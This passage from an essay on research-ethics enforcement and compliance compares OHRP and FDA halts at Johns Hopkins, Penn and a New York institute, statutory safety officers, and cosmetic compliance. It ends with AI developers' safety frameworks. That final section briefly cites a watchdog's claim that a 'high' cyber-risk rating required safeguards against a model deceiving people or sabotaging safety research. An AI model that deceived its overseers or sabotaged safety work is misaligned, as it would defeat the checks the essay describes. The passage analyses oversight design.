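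- The consent form called the chemical a "medication" and didn't mention lung damage.
- The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The investigators gave the chemical to others before that person had recovered and before they told the board.

OHRP had also sent a team to Hopkins for three days to examine the whole review system. The team read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to tapes of board meetings. Federal rules require a board to discuss all except the lower-risk studies at a full meeting, but at Hopkins a subcommittee dealt with most of them and the full boards never discussed those individually. The medical school had no minutes yet for 18 of its last 21 board meetings.

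OHRP suspended Hopkins's assurance the day after the visit ended, even though it praised the boards' "sincere commitment" and suspected that the medical school's two boards had too much work. In Kagan and Scholz's terms, Hopkins looked more like an organizational incompetent than an amoral calculator, so it needed a consultant more than a policeman.

The suspension covered about 2,400 studies with 15,000 patients and volunteers, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. Researchers had to stop enrolling people, and those already enrolled could continue only if that was in their best interests. The suspended assurance didn't cover the School of Public Health or the main undergraduate campus, so their research wasn't suspended.

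### Hopkins objects

Edward Miller, the dean of the medical school, called the measures "draconian" in an interview with PBS. He argued that Hopkins had run clinical trials for over a hundred years and had lost one healthy volunteer. He also thought OHRP didn't understand what a halt would do to patients, although its letter had made an exception for patients who would be worse off if they stopped.

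Miller's complaint about the lack of warning was stronger. OHRP had written to Hopkins about its boards in October 2000. Hopkins replied in December, heard nothing for seven months and assumed that OHRP was satisfied. OHRP answered that the matter had remained open, and that only the visit had revealed how serious the problems were. That explains why OHRP acted in July, but not why it hadn't replied to Hopkins's letter. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted an enforcer to give plenty of warning before each step, but OHRP went from advice to the top sanction after months of silence. Still, several of the July findings repeated advice from October, including that board members should properly discuss each ongoing study before renewing its approval.

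PBS also asked why OHRP hadn't stopped only the asthma study. Ernest Prentice, a University of Nebraska official who advised OHRP on compliance, replied that OHRP had acted because of the faults in the program, not necessarily because of the death. Those faults are a good reason to look beyond one study, since a board's approval means little if the board never discussed the research. But OHRP could have addressed them by suspending only the studies that had missed a proper review, and within three days it had more or less done so.

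### Reopening in a hurry

Hopkins submitted a reform plan on July 21. The next day the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) reinstated the assurance with restrictions. Lower-risk studies could resume if a board had properly approved them. Riskier studies could resume if a board had individually discussed and approved them at a full meeting within the past year. All other studies had to wait for that kind of review. Hopkins also had to send OHRP monthly progress reports.

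Accounts differ on how many of the suspended studies resumed at once. Bren (2001) wrote in the FDA's magazine that OHRP reinstated most of them, but according to one press report at the time, the number was about 750, less than a third. The lower figure fits better with OHRP's finding that the boards had seldom discussed studies individually.

Hopkins may have reopened quickly partly because of its standing, since most universities probably couldn't get a cabinet member to respond within a day. Miller told PBS that he had contacted the HHS secretary, Tommy Thompson, who responded the next morning, and that OHRP and Hopkins were working on a plan together.

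The boards that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) considered overworked now had a huge backlog. The medical school's boards had met about 21 times in the previous nine months, but they held meetings every weekday in the week after the reinstatement. In October OHRP sent Hopkins its comments on the minutes. One board had approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist in the room, although the chair remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here." A member thought one consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix". The board approved a study that an investigator who wasn't on the board had added to the end of the agenda, although the investigator seems to have been the only person present who had read the documents.

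The suspension had therefore created pressure to approve research without reading it properly, the practice OHRP was trying to stop. But the Bayview board, which had approved the fatal study, impressed OHRP with the quality of its reviews despite a couple of lapses.

In August 2002 the Office for Human Research Protections (2002) lifted the last restrictions after finding a "markedly enhanced" system. The full suspension had lasted three days and the restrictions thirteen months.

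### A smaller halt that lasted longer

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial on September 17, 1999. The university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy stopped that trial immediately, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*. Four months later the FDA (2000) put all eight of the institute's applications to test experimental treatments on hold. The FDA had inspected one study, found serious deficiencies in its monitoring, and reasoned that participants in the others might face "a significant and unreasonable risk". The institute couldn't resume until it had explained who would monitor its studies and had checked each one for violations.

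The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000) reported that the FDA's list of 18 possible violations included enrolling an ineligible patient and failing to report the deaths of monkeys in earlier tests until after Gelsinger had died. The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had led to the death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. The FDA had imposed the hold because of the risk to other participants, which the institute's response didn't address. BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000) reported that the FDA rejected the response in March and extended the hold indefinitely.

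A year after the hold began, the university asked to restart two of the eight trials and planned to drop the other six. The provost said in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001) that gene therapy had moved on and many of the trials were no longer worth doing. A temporary hold can thus end a study permanently if the field moves quickly enough.

The FDA also sought to sanction the institute's director, James Wilson. It told him that he had "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations" and that this was grounds for barring him from receiving experimental drugs for research (FDA, 2002). A personal sanction spares uninvolved colleagues, but this one was still pending more than two years after the death. Hopkins acted faster against the leader of its asthma study, Alkis Togias, by suspending ten of his projects. He remained on staff and faced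 no other discipline, according to CBS News.

### Two years of escalation in New York

In 2021 a participant died by suicide in a New York State Psychiatric Institute trial of a Parkinson's drug in older adults with depression. The participant had received a placebo. The approved protocol excluded people taking antidepressants, but the researchers enrolled some of them anyway and weaned them off their medication, which can increase the risk of suicide, as The Transmitter's *FDA describes ‘objectionable conditions’ at New York State Psychiatric Institute* explains. Neither the protocol nor the consent form mentioned this.

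The Office for Human Research Protections (2023) described what happened next:

1. In August 2021 the institute's review board stopped the trial from enrolling anyone new.
2. In October the federal agency that funded the trial suspended three of the investigator's other projects.
3. By late November the board had suspended five of his studies, and OHRP began an inspection.
4. In December OHRP widened its investigation to all the institute's HHS-funded research on people.
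5. Over the next year and a half, the institute's audits and monitoring found violations by several other investigators.
6. On June 12, 2023, the institute paused all its research on people voluntarily.
7. On June 23, OHRP restricted the assurance, which made the halt compulsory for HHS-funded studies.

This is much closer to the enforcement pyramid than what happened at Hopkins. The review board had acted quickly after the death, but OHRP found that it had missed obvious problems before. In another study, the board had asked the same investigator to add the weaning procedure to both the protocol and the consent form, but he added it only to the protocol. The board approved the incomplete form anyway and reapproved it several times.

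The last two steps fit the theory less well. The institute had looked for violations, reported them and stopped its own research, and OHRP imposed the top sanction eleven days later. Much of the evidence came from the institute's own reports. OHRP called the pause "a commendable start" but wanted outside reviewers involved before any research resumed. That was a reasonable demand, because an institution that stops voluntarily can also restart when it likes. But other institutions may conclude from the case that a thorough audit is dangerous.

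| | Johns Hopkins | Pennsylvania | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time before the halt** | 7 weeks after the death | 4 months after the death | 23 months after the board learned of the death |
| **What stopped** | About 2,400 studies | 8 applications, 5 of them with active studies | 417 studies, including those in the voluntary pause |
| **Legal basis** | Suspension of the assurance (45 CFR 46.103) | Clinical hold for unreasonable risk (21 CFR 312.42) | Restriction of the assurance (45 CFR 46.103) |
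| **Duration** | 3 days, then 13 months of restrictions | Over a year | 18 months |

The New York total comes from *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* (Becker's Hospital Review). The program that was by far the largest reopened first. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if a sanction becomes harder to sustain as more patients and money depend on the research.

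### What happens to the internal offices

In both HHS cases, the institution put more resources into oversight. Hopkins went from two review boards to four at its medical school, hired more staff and appointed a vice dean for clinical investigation. Before the halt in New York, the review board's director was doing work that two directors had once shared. Afterward, the institute created a compliance office with three full-time staff, and later hired experts for several key positions.

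Added oversight sometimes gave authority to outsiders rather than to the people already overseeing the research. When HHS lifted the New York restriction in January 2025, the institute was transferring its studies to outside review boards while it rebuilt its own. Before a study can recruit anyone, an outside governance board has to approve a report on whether the research team is ready. Monitors then check the study after the first participant enrolls, after the third, and six months after the first. If an outside compliance firm has concerns about the monitors' findings, the principal investigator has to stop enrolling people.

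Hopkins also consulted an outside commercial review board, as did other suspended institutions, including the universities of Rochester and Colorado (Emanuel, *Research Ethics Boards*, 2006). But outsiders lack the working relationships that helped Eastern's health physicists find out about problems early.

The evidence for more caution and paperwork is weaker. Three years after Roche's death, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2004) reported a suggestion that students in a research course should make up their data so they wouldn't have to wait for the review board. The students were on the main campus, which the suspension hadn't covered, so some of the caution may have spread there. The University of Pittsburgh expected its review office to process 27 percent more submissions in 2002 than in 2000, but it attributed the increase to growth in research.

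### Does the threat make persuasion work?

If Ayres and Braithwaite are right about severe sanctions, institutions would have listened to OHRP's advice in 2000, because the threat was real. Johnson cites a count of eight institutions, including Duke University Medical Center, where federal officials had shut down research programs since the fall of 1998. Prentice told PBS that he had been on ten OHRP inspections prompted by suspected violations and a fifth of them had led to shutdowns.

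Hopkins is therefore an awkward case for the theory. According to Miller, it set up a second group to review studies after OHRP's letter of October 2000, but most studies still didn't get a proper discussion. One explanation is that Hopkins didn't think it was breaking the rules, and the threat of even a severe sanction can't persuade people to fix something they believe is working. Hopkins defended its use of subcommittees even after the suspension.

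After OHRP suspended its research, Hopkins produced a plan in two days and rebuilt its review system in about a year. This is good evidence that suspension changes an institution. It is weaker evidence on whether the threat of suspension makes advice more effective at other institutions, which may have improved quietly or may have had nothing to fix. OHRP also judged Hopkins's recovery by its boards, staff, training and procedures, so it isn't clear whether fewer volunteers were harmed.

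OHRP can use its power more selectively. In 2004 it restricted Cornell's assurance and required the review board to re-examine all active research involving children, according to *Prenatal Dexamethasone for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia*. A restriction like this is stronger than a critical letter but less severe than a complete halt, and it doesn't affect most other researchers.

The New York halt seems to be OHRP's most recent institution-wide action of this kind. Lisa Buchanan, former director of OHRP's compliance division, recalled in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that the investigation took up perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the division's time. HHS closed the case in April 2025 but asked for monthly reports until at least December 2026, and planned a follow-up visit if it had the resources. By June 2026, OHRP had 10 employees in an office designed for 42,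 according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026), an advocacy newsletter. They were responsible for overseeing 13,000 institutions.

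## Safety officers whose powers come from the law

An office with ten employees can't watch 13,000 institutions closely, but the law can require each institution to name an employee to watch it from inside. The law gives this employee, called a designated officer, personal safety duties and powers. The officer can act alone, while a committee usually has to vote before it suspends a study. Eastern's coordinators had only the authority that the university chose to give them, but an employer that withholds a designated officer's powers breaks the law.

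### Four officers

American hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material need a radiation safety officer, whose job the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out in *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*. Federal regulations (42 CFR 73.9) require laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to have a responsible official. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* requires every medicine manufacturer to have a Qualified Person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to have a data protection officer.

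| | Radiation safety officer | Responsible official | Qualified Person | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Management appoints; the officer accepts in writing | The institution nominates; the government approves after a security check | The manufacturer appoints someone with a relevant degree and, usually, two years' experience | The employer appoints |
| **Personal duties** | Run the radiation protection program | Ensure compliance, inspect every registered space yearly, report to the government | Certify that each batch meets the law and its marketing authorization | Advise, monitor compliance, deal with the regulator |
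| **Power to stop or release** | Can stop unsafe operations | Acts for the institution; no express power to stop work | No batch may go on sale without the certificate | None |
| **Protection** | General ban on retaliation for raising safety concerns (10 CFR 30.7) | None in the section that creates the role | None against dismissal, but the authorities must hear at once of an unexpected replacement | The employer may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job |
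| **Liability** | The NRC can act against individuals for deliberate misconduct (10 CFR 30.10) | Civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual, before inflation (42 U.S.C. 262a) | Administrative or professional discipline; suspension while a case is open | Fines fall on the employer |

Even these powers mostly reach the officer through the employer. The NRC orders the hospital, not its physicians, to give the radiation safety officer enough "authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to stop unsafe operations. The hospital must also put the officer's authority in writing. Under the NRC's *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs*, management and the officer both sign, and the hospital keeps the records for as long as it holds its licence. The North Carolina Radiation Protection Section supplies a form, the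 *Memorandum of RSO Duties and Responsibilities*, which lists "stopping unsafe activities" among the officer's duties. If a physician questions the officer's right to interrupt a treatment, the officer can show the document that management signed.

The responsible official's power is vaguer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, each institution has only one such official at a time, and the FBI does the official's security check. The institution must give the official authority over security, containment and incident response. The program also expects the official to be senior enough for laboratory staff to recognize that authority, which is a sensible way to address the problem of rank. But it describes the official's influence over operations, personnel and facilities as "direct input", which is weaker than the power to give orders. In case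 the official fails, the rules require the official to give everyone the contact details of two federal hotlines for reporting concerns anonymously.

The data protection officer has the strongest job protection but the weakest powers. The officer reports directly to top management, and the employer may not give instructions about how to do the job, but the officer can only advise and monitor. The protection is also limited, because an employer can usually give a reason for dismissal unrelated to the officer's duties. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its officer in 2018 and cited a reorganization. German law allows such a dismissal only for serious cause, even when the reason is unrelated to the officer's duties, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep this stricter rule. Officers in countries without such a rule have less protection.

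Two of the four sets of rules are changing. The EU published a replacement for the medicines directive on December 3, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). A compromise text from the Council of the EU still relies on Qualified Persons to release batches. In the United States, the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, would let a temporary radiation safety officer serve for 120 days a year instead of 60 and exempt some hospitals from having a radiation safety committee. The NRC's explanation of these changes doesn't mention altering the power to stop work. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for March 2027.

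### Stopping work and releasing it

The radiation safety officer may stop work, whereas a medicine can't go on sale until the Qualified Person signs. The two powers differ most when the officer does nothing, because treatments then continue but the medicine stays off sale. To stop a treatment, the radiation safety officer has to find out about the hazard, judge it serious enough, and interrupt colleagues who may have a patient on the table. NRC guidance for manufacturers, quoted in the Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?*, calls for "independent authority to stop operations", but an officer can't use that authority without knowing about the problem.

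The medicine stays in the warehouse until the Qualified Person signs, so the production staff have to bring the evidence. The Qualified Person can hold the medicine back by refusing to sign, without having to catch anyone or escalate from a warning to a penalty.

Release authority also avoids much of the trouble that turnover and slow detection cause in Scholz's game. A manufacturer gains little by waiting for a Qualified Person to leave, because the successor must also certify every batch. Slow detection matters less because the check comes before the sale.

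The drawback is that somebody has to be available to sign, so the European Union requires manufacturers to have a Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at their disposal. A person who signs many similar batches may also stop reading closely, as some of the overworked review boards at Johns Hopkins did.

Release authority suits work that comes in separate units with a written standard for each. A research laboratory may change its procedure several times a week, and few scientists could work if an officer had to approve every change. An ethics committee's approval of a new study is a form of release, but the investigator can then continue until somebody stops the study or the approval expires. Stop authority is probably more practical for most laboratory hazards, provided the officer visits often enough to know when to use it.

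### A batch that fails its test

Suppose a factory has made 400,000 heart tablets. The marketing authorization requires them to contain between 95 and 105 percent of the stated dose, and the samples average 93 percent. A wholesaler is waiting and the production manager thinks the difference is harmless, but the Qualified Person declines to certify the batch.

The production manager may be right about the harm, but that isn't what the certificate is about. The Qualified Person has to certify that the batch meets the authorization, and it doesn't. The company can look for a laboratory error and, if it finds one, test again. Otherwise its managers have four ways around the refusal, none of them attractive:

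- They can ask another Qualified Person, if the company has one, who would then take personal responsibility for the same test results.
- The head of the company can sign, but only if he or she holds the licence personally and has the required degree and experience.
- They can replace the Qualified Person, but if the replacement is unexpected, the authorities must hear of it immediately.
- They can ship the tablets without a certificate. Inspectors may enter the premises at any time and can read the register of certified batches, which the company must keep for at least five years, so the gap could be easy to find.

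The presidents in Braithwaite's study could overrule a quality director in writing, but a European president can't release the tablets without being personally qualified. The law thus prevents a superior from overruling the enforcer, which is how most internal enforcers lose.

The directive still leaves a gap because it requires a register of certified batches but not of refusals. If a colleague agrees to sign, an inspector may see the signature without learning that somebody else had refused. The Qualified Person also depends on other people's test results. If the laboratory had written down 100 percent instead of 93, the batch would probably have gone out with a valid certificate. Braithwaite's quality manager guarded against this by slipping weak samples into his own laboratory's work.

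A radiation safety officer would have a harder time in a similar dispute. Suppose a safety interlock on a treatment room door fails on a busy morning. The staff can keep treating patients by posting someone at the door, and they may not report the failure. If the officer finds out and halts treatment, the waiting patients are a strong reason to restart, and the officer has to refuse until the interlock is repaired.

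### Do these officers act independently?

In the drug companies Braithwaite studied, presidents seldom overruled their quality directors, which suggests that a veto can remain effective under commercial pressure if overriding it leaves a record. But those companies had chosen to protect their quality directors. A company that appoints a Qualified Person only because the law requires it has less reason to want a tough one, and the directive allows it to hire someone pliable who meets the minimum qualifications.

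Personal liability can strengthen an officer's position. A Qualified Person under pressure to certify a batch of medicine can reply that signing could end their career, which is harder to argue with than an opinion about the quality of the batch. Liability also encourages caution, since an officer is much more likely to be disciplined for certifying a bad batch than for holding back a good one.

But liability can also turn the officer into a scapegoat who does more to shield colleagues from the law than to protect patients from the company. In *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), Braithwaite reported that some American executives spoke of a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Their companies had assigned responsibility so that one person would take the blame if something went wrong, and that person could expect to move to a safer post after some time in the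 job.

American food and drug law partly remedies this by holding the most powerful person responsible as well. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He hadn't caused the infestation, but he had the authority to deal with it. His fine was only $250, but an executive who shares the liability has a reason to listen to the safety officer.

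An institution may fail to report an infection even when the law requires it to. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory covered by the pathogen rules. The university had a responsible official throughout, but it didn't tell the federal government until April 2007, after a watchdog group asked for its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then suspended all the university's work with pathogens covered by the rules. An official who reports an infection exposes his or her own employer to investigation, as an animal committee does when it votes to suspend a study.

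The evidence on data protection officers is broader but comes mostly from the officers themselves. European regulators surveyed thousands of them in 2023, and most said their organizations did not tell them how to do their jobs. The regulators also found officers who lacked resources, had conflicting duties or had no regular access to top management. Officers who have given in to pressure may not want to admit it to a regulator, so actual conditions could be somewhat worse.

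Cases like Texas A&M's become public because something went wrong. When a Qualified Person refuses to release a batch, the batch never reaches a pharmacy and the refusal rarely makes news. Published cases therefore can't show how often these officers resist pressure.

### A chief safety officer for AI companies

AI companies already appoint safety leaders voluntarily, and some people want the law to require it. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation. It would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework that covers five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and name an officer responsible for maintaining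 it and carrying it out.

The blueprint gives this officer no power to stop work or approve a release. It doesn't require the government to approve the appointment, and it sets no personal penalty if the officer fails. It would protect whistleblowers in general, presumably including the officer.

The title "Chief Safety Officer" comes from a fictional story that ARI published to show how the system might work. In the story, a company called Unicorn AI wants to start using a new model internally. The company's own tests put the model just below the danger threshold for cyberattacks in its framework, but federal evaluators get further with the model and conclude that it is above the threshold. The examiners send the Chief Safety Officer a letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Meanwhile, it halts internal use of the model, as its framework requires.

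The officer in this story is a point of contact, and events would go much the same way if the letter went to the chief executive. The halt happens because the company published a promise and examiners hold it to that promise. A good argument for this design is that a rule that applies automatically doesn't depend on one employee's courage. But the company's own tests had missed the danger, and only outsiders found it. An officer who had to certify the model beforehand would have had a personal reason to question tests that put it just below the threshold.

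The federal review is also weaker than a Qualified Person's signature because it has a deadline. Evaluators have 30 days, with extensions only for cause, and if they find nothing in that time, the company may go ahead. ARI defends the deadline by arguing that a review without one amounts to an indefinite hold. The deadline does protect companies from a slow government, but it also allows a model to be released without the evaluators' approval, whereas a batch can never be released until a Qualified Person signs for it.

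Giving an AI company's officer that kind of authority would be difficult. A Qualified Person compares test results with a specification, and nobody has an equally precise specification for a safe model. The minimum standards in ARI's blueprint could supply part of one. The officer would also need a clear moment to sign. Since the blueprint counts internal use as deployment, that moment could come before employees start using a model, not just before customers do. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is qualified, in a field with no equivalent of the pharmacist's degree.

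An AI safety officer would also face more pressure than a Qualified Person. A drug company will soon have another batch, but an AI company may release only a few major models a year, each of them expensive, with investors and competitors watching. An officer who refused to sign could cost the company more in a month than most Qualified Persons could in a career. The blueprint includes neither the data protection officer's safeguard against dismissal nor the European rule on unexpected replacements, and this pressure makes both worth adding. Under such a rule, a company that suddenly replaced its safety officer during a dispute over a release would have to tell the regulator immediately.

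## When compliance structures are only for show

Cosmetic compliance means having structures that display conformity without changing conduct. For example, a company could appoint a safety officer with every power the law requires and still run its business exactly as before. An office can assure outside authorities that the organization is trying to deter violations even if it deters none. Baer's earlier definition of compliance, which she quotes in *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World* (2025), covers both deterrence and this assurance.

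### How structures become evidence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this can happen even if nobody sets out to deceive. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes her 1992 article. They created things an outsider could see, such as grievance procedures and policies against harassment, which Edelman called symbolic structures. In her account, which Edelman (2016) developed into a book, these structures spread from employer to employer until judges accepted them as evidence of compliance, so employers helped set the standard by which courts judged them.

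A symbolic structure can also work. A grievance procedure may protect people, but a judge who only checks that it exists won't find out.

Edelman and her colleagues tested the argument in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the presence of the right structures that an employer hadn't discriminated. They did this most when the employee had little clout, or when the case depended on something about the organization that judges couldn't observe. A later article, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a working grievance procedure should prevent some discrimination.

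Laboratory safety is also hard to observe, so an inspector has good reason to look at training courses and organization charts instead.

The law can also give organizations a reason to keep compliance structures that don't reduce misconduct. Krawiec pointed out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law, in fields from environmental law to health care, reduces or removes an organization's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures. She found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, and concluded that they may largely be window dressing.

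Baer is more positive, arguing that compliance has added enough value to keep growing despite notable failures. But growth is weak evidence of value, because companies would also buy more compliance services if they only wanted protection from lawsuits.

### What 999 businesses had in place

In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, Parker and Nielsen (2006) used the survey of large Australian businesses described earlier to see which compliance structures companies had. The survey had 21 yes-or-no questions about systems for complying with competition and consumer law.

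| Type of structure | Average share in place | Most common | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling complaints | 57% | A system for customers' complaints (91%) | A hotline for complaints about compliance (13%) |
| Communication and training | 31% | A written policy (45%) | Computer-based training (17%) |
| Management accountability and whistleblowing | 30% | A written policy to protect whistleblowers (43%) | Systematic outside audits (17%) |
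| Measurement and discipline | 13% | Compliance targets in the corporate plan (20%) | Having disciplined an employee in the past five years (12%) |

Forty-six percent of the businesses had a quarter or fewer of the 21 compliance elements, and only 6 percent had more than three-quarters. Parker and Nielsen called the overall picture "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". The elements businesses did have were mostly ones they needed anyway, such as a way to deal with unhappy customers, or cheap ones, such as a written policy.

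The figure for discipline is the most revealing, but it's also ambiguous, because a business where nobody broke the policy had nobody to discipline, and many businesses had no policy. At most about 27 percent of the businesses with a written policy disciplined anyone.

A partial system isn't necessarily cosmetic. Businesses with more of the elements tended to report managing compliance better day to day, and in the same survey, better management was associated with better compliance. Parker and Nielsen therefore think a regulator can reasonably treat formal structures as a rough sign of good practice. But the businesses supplied all these answers themselves, so the correlations may partly reflect a wish to look good on every question.

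Enforcement seems to have pushed businesses beyond the easy steps. Allowing for size and industry, businesses that the Australian regulator had investigated in the past six years had more of every type of compliance structure except complaint handling. Those that it had also required to have a compliance system had more measurement and discipline as well.

Parker and Nielsen also doubt that courts are easily fooled. The lender Wizard told a court that it had a full-time compliance officer and a new rule that lawyers must approve its television advertisements. Cross-examination showed that the officer had other duties and that the rule essentially required what Wizard was already supposed to be doing. The company never produced its written program. But few businesses face this kind of questioning. In 2003–04 the regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took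 20 to court.

### Show or failure?

Wizard appears to have cited its compliance program to reduce a penalty. Other companies intend their systems to work, but the systems fail in practice. The parent company of a firm in a Queensland price-fixing cartel introduced training manuals, seminars and a computer course on competition law. None of the three managers involved attended any training while the cartel was operating, and the company had no way to make sure they did.

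A manager at another member of the cartel, Tyco, knew that his staff were meeting competitors. He did nothing to stop them until about 1996, when he organized compliance seminars. One employee kept going to the cartel's meetings until May 1997. The manager may have hoped the seminars would end the practice, or he may have wanted to be able to say he had held them. The statement of facts agreed by the regulator and the defendants doesn't show which.

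A responsive enforcer needs to know whether a company means well or is only pretending to comply. A company that means well but can't get its managers to attend training needs help with its system, while one that is pretending has already learned that appearing to comply is easier than complying and will probably respond to advice by pretending again. Both can produce the same manual at first, so the enforcer can tell more from what the company does after learning that its system failed.

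### Promises made under threat

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

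This is awkward for the enforcement pyramid, which relies on the threat of escalation to make persuasion work. But Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the threat to stay in the background, and surveillance without an explicit threat comes close to that. The findings are a bigger problem higher up the pyramid, where the enforcer has already threatened a sanction and the company offers to reform. Under the theory, the enforcer should ease off once the company cooperates. If a new committee and a training plan count as cooperation, the company can get leniency with the kind of promise that Short and Toffel found less reliable.

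An enforcer can keep the pyramid but change what a violator must do to be forgiven. A safety office that has threatened to close a laboratory could lift the threat when the PI submits a plan, or only after two unannounced visits find the waste properly labelled. The findings support waiting for the visits. But visits cost more, and in Scholz's model close monitoring can put off people who are already willing to comply, so the office should save the visits for people who promised to comply only under pressure.

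Regulators probably threaten the companies they trust least, and those companies might have broken a voluntary promise too, so the threats may not have caused the promises to fail. Parker and Nielsen's results don't necessarily conflict with Short and Toffel's. A business forced to adopt a compliance system may well end up with more structures, as in Australia, and still change its conduct less than a business that volunteered.

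### How Eastern passed its audit

Eastern University made its promise to the EPA under threat of heavy fines. Many of its staff believed in the system it built, and its coordinators did much of the real work through relational regulation. But Huising and Silbey found that the staff also stage-managed the official test.

The safety team picked "bad actors" for its practice audit, partly to show how badly they would do and partly to keep them out of the official audit. Huising and Silbey call these scientists "sacrificial lambs".

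The effect on the official sample depends on numbers they don't give. As an invented example, suppose 50 of Eastern's 500 laboratories were badly run and the practice audit used up 20 of those. The share of badly run laboratories among the rest would fall from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The auditors would probably still meet some bad actors, but they would get too favorable a picture of Eastern.

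The head of radiation protection hoped for a good but imperfect score that would keep up the pressure for long-term change. He thought some colleagues also wanted an imperfect score, to protect their budgets, and summed up their reasoning as "Poor result … more resources."

The auditors found Eastern fully compliant because it had a well-designed system, even though many faculty and some administrators didn't know the system well. This mattered less to the result because the system could identify those people and respond to them. Eastern had already required all faculty to sign a statement that they had read their responsibilities. But a signature was poor evidence that a professor knew what to do, since Eastern's own surveys repeatedly showed that familiarity varied widely.

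This resembles the deference Edelman described, since the auditors passed the system largely because of its design, even though they saw that people didn't know it. In their defense, the decree had asked for a system, and no university can make every professor an expert on it. The staging doesn't prove that Eastern's system was cosmetic. The coordinators who traced the drains did so to help scientists, whatever the auditors saw. But the staging does make the audit weaker evidence of safe laboratories than the words "full compliance" suggest.

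### Do AI developers follow their own frameworks?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that laws like this let the companies decide what their frameworks say and check their own compliance. AI developers write much of the standard themselves, unlike Edelman's employers, who had to interpret a vague law. Because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they also have a reason to word them loosely.

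Much of the wording in companies' safety frameworks is already loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. When a company revises a commitment openly, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in 2026, outsiders can at least dispute the change.

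Those scores rate documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring conduct by checking 16 companies against promises made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

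A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence from the company by the end of 2024. A company might have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and Apple made its promises only five months before the cutoff. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that companies broke them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardized external audits exist. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes didn't make clear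 who had the authority to decide.

The most detailed public dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "high", the first of its models rated that high. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said a "high" rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

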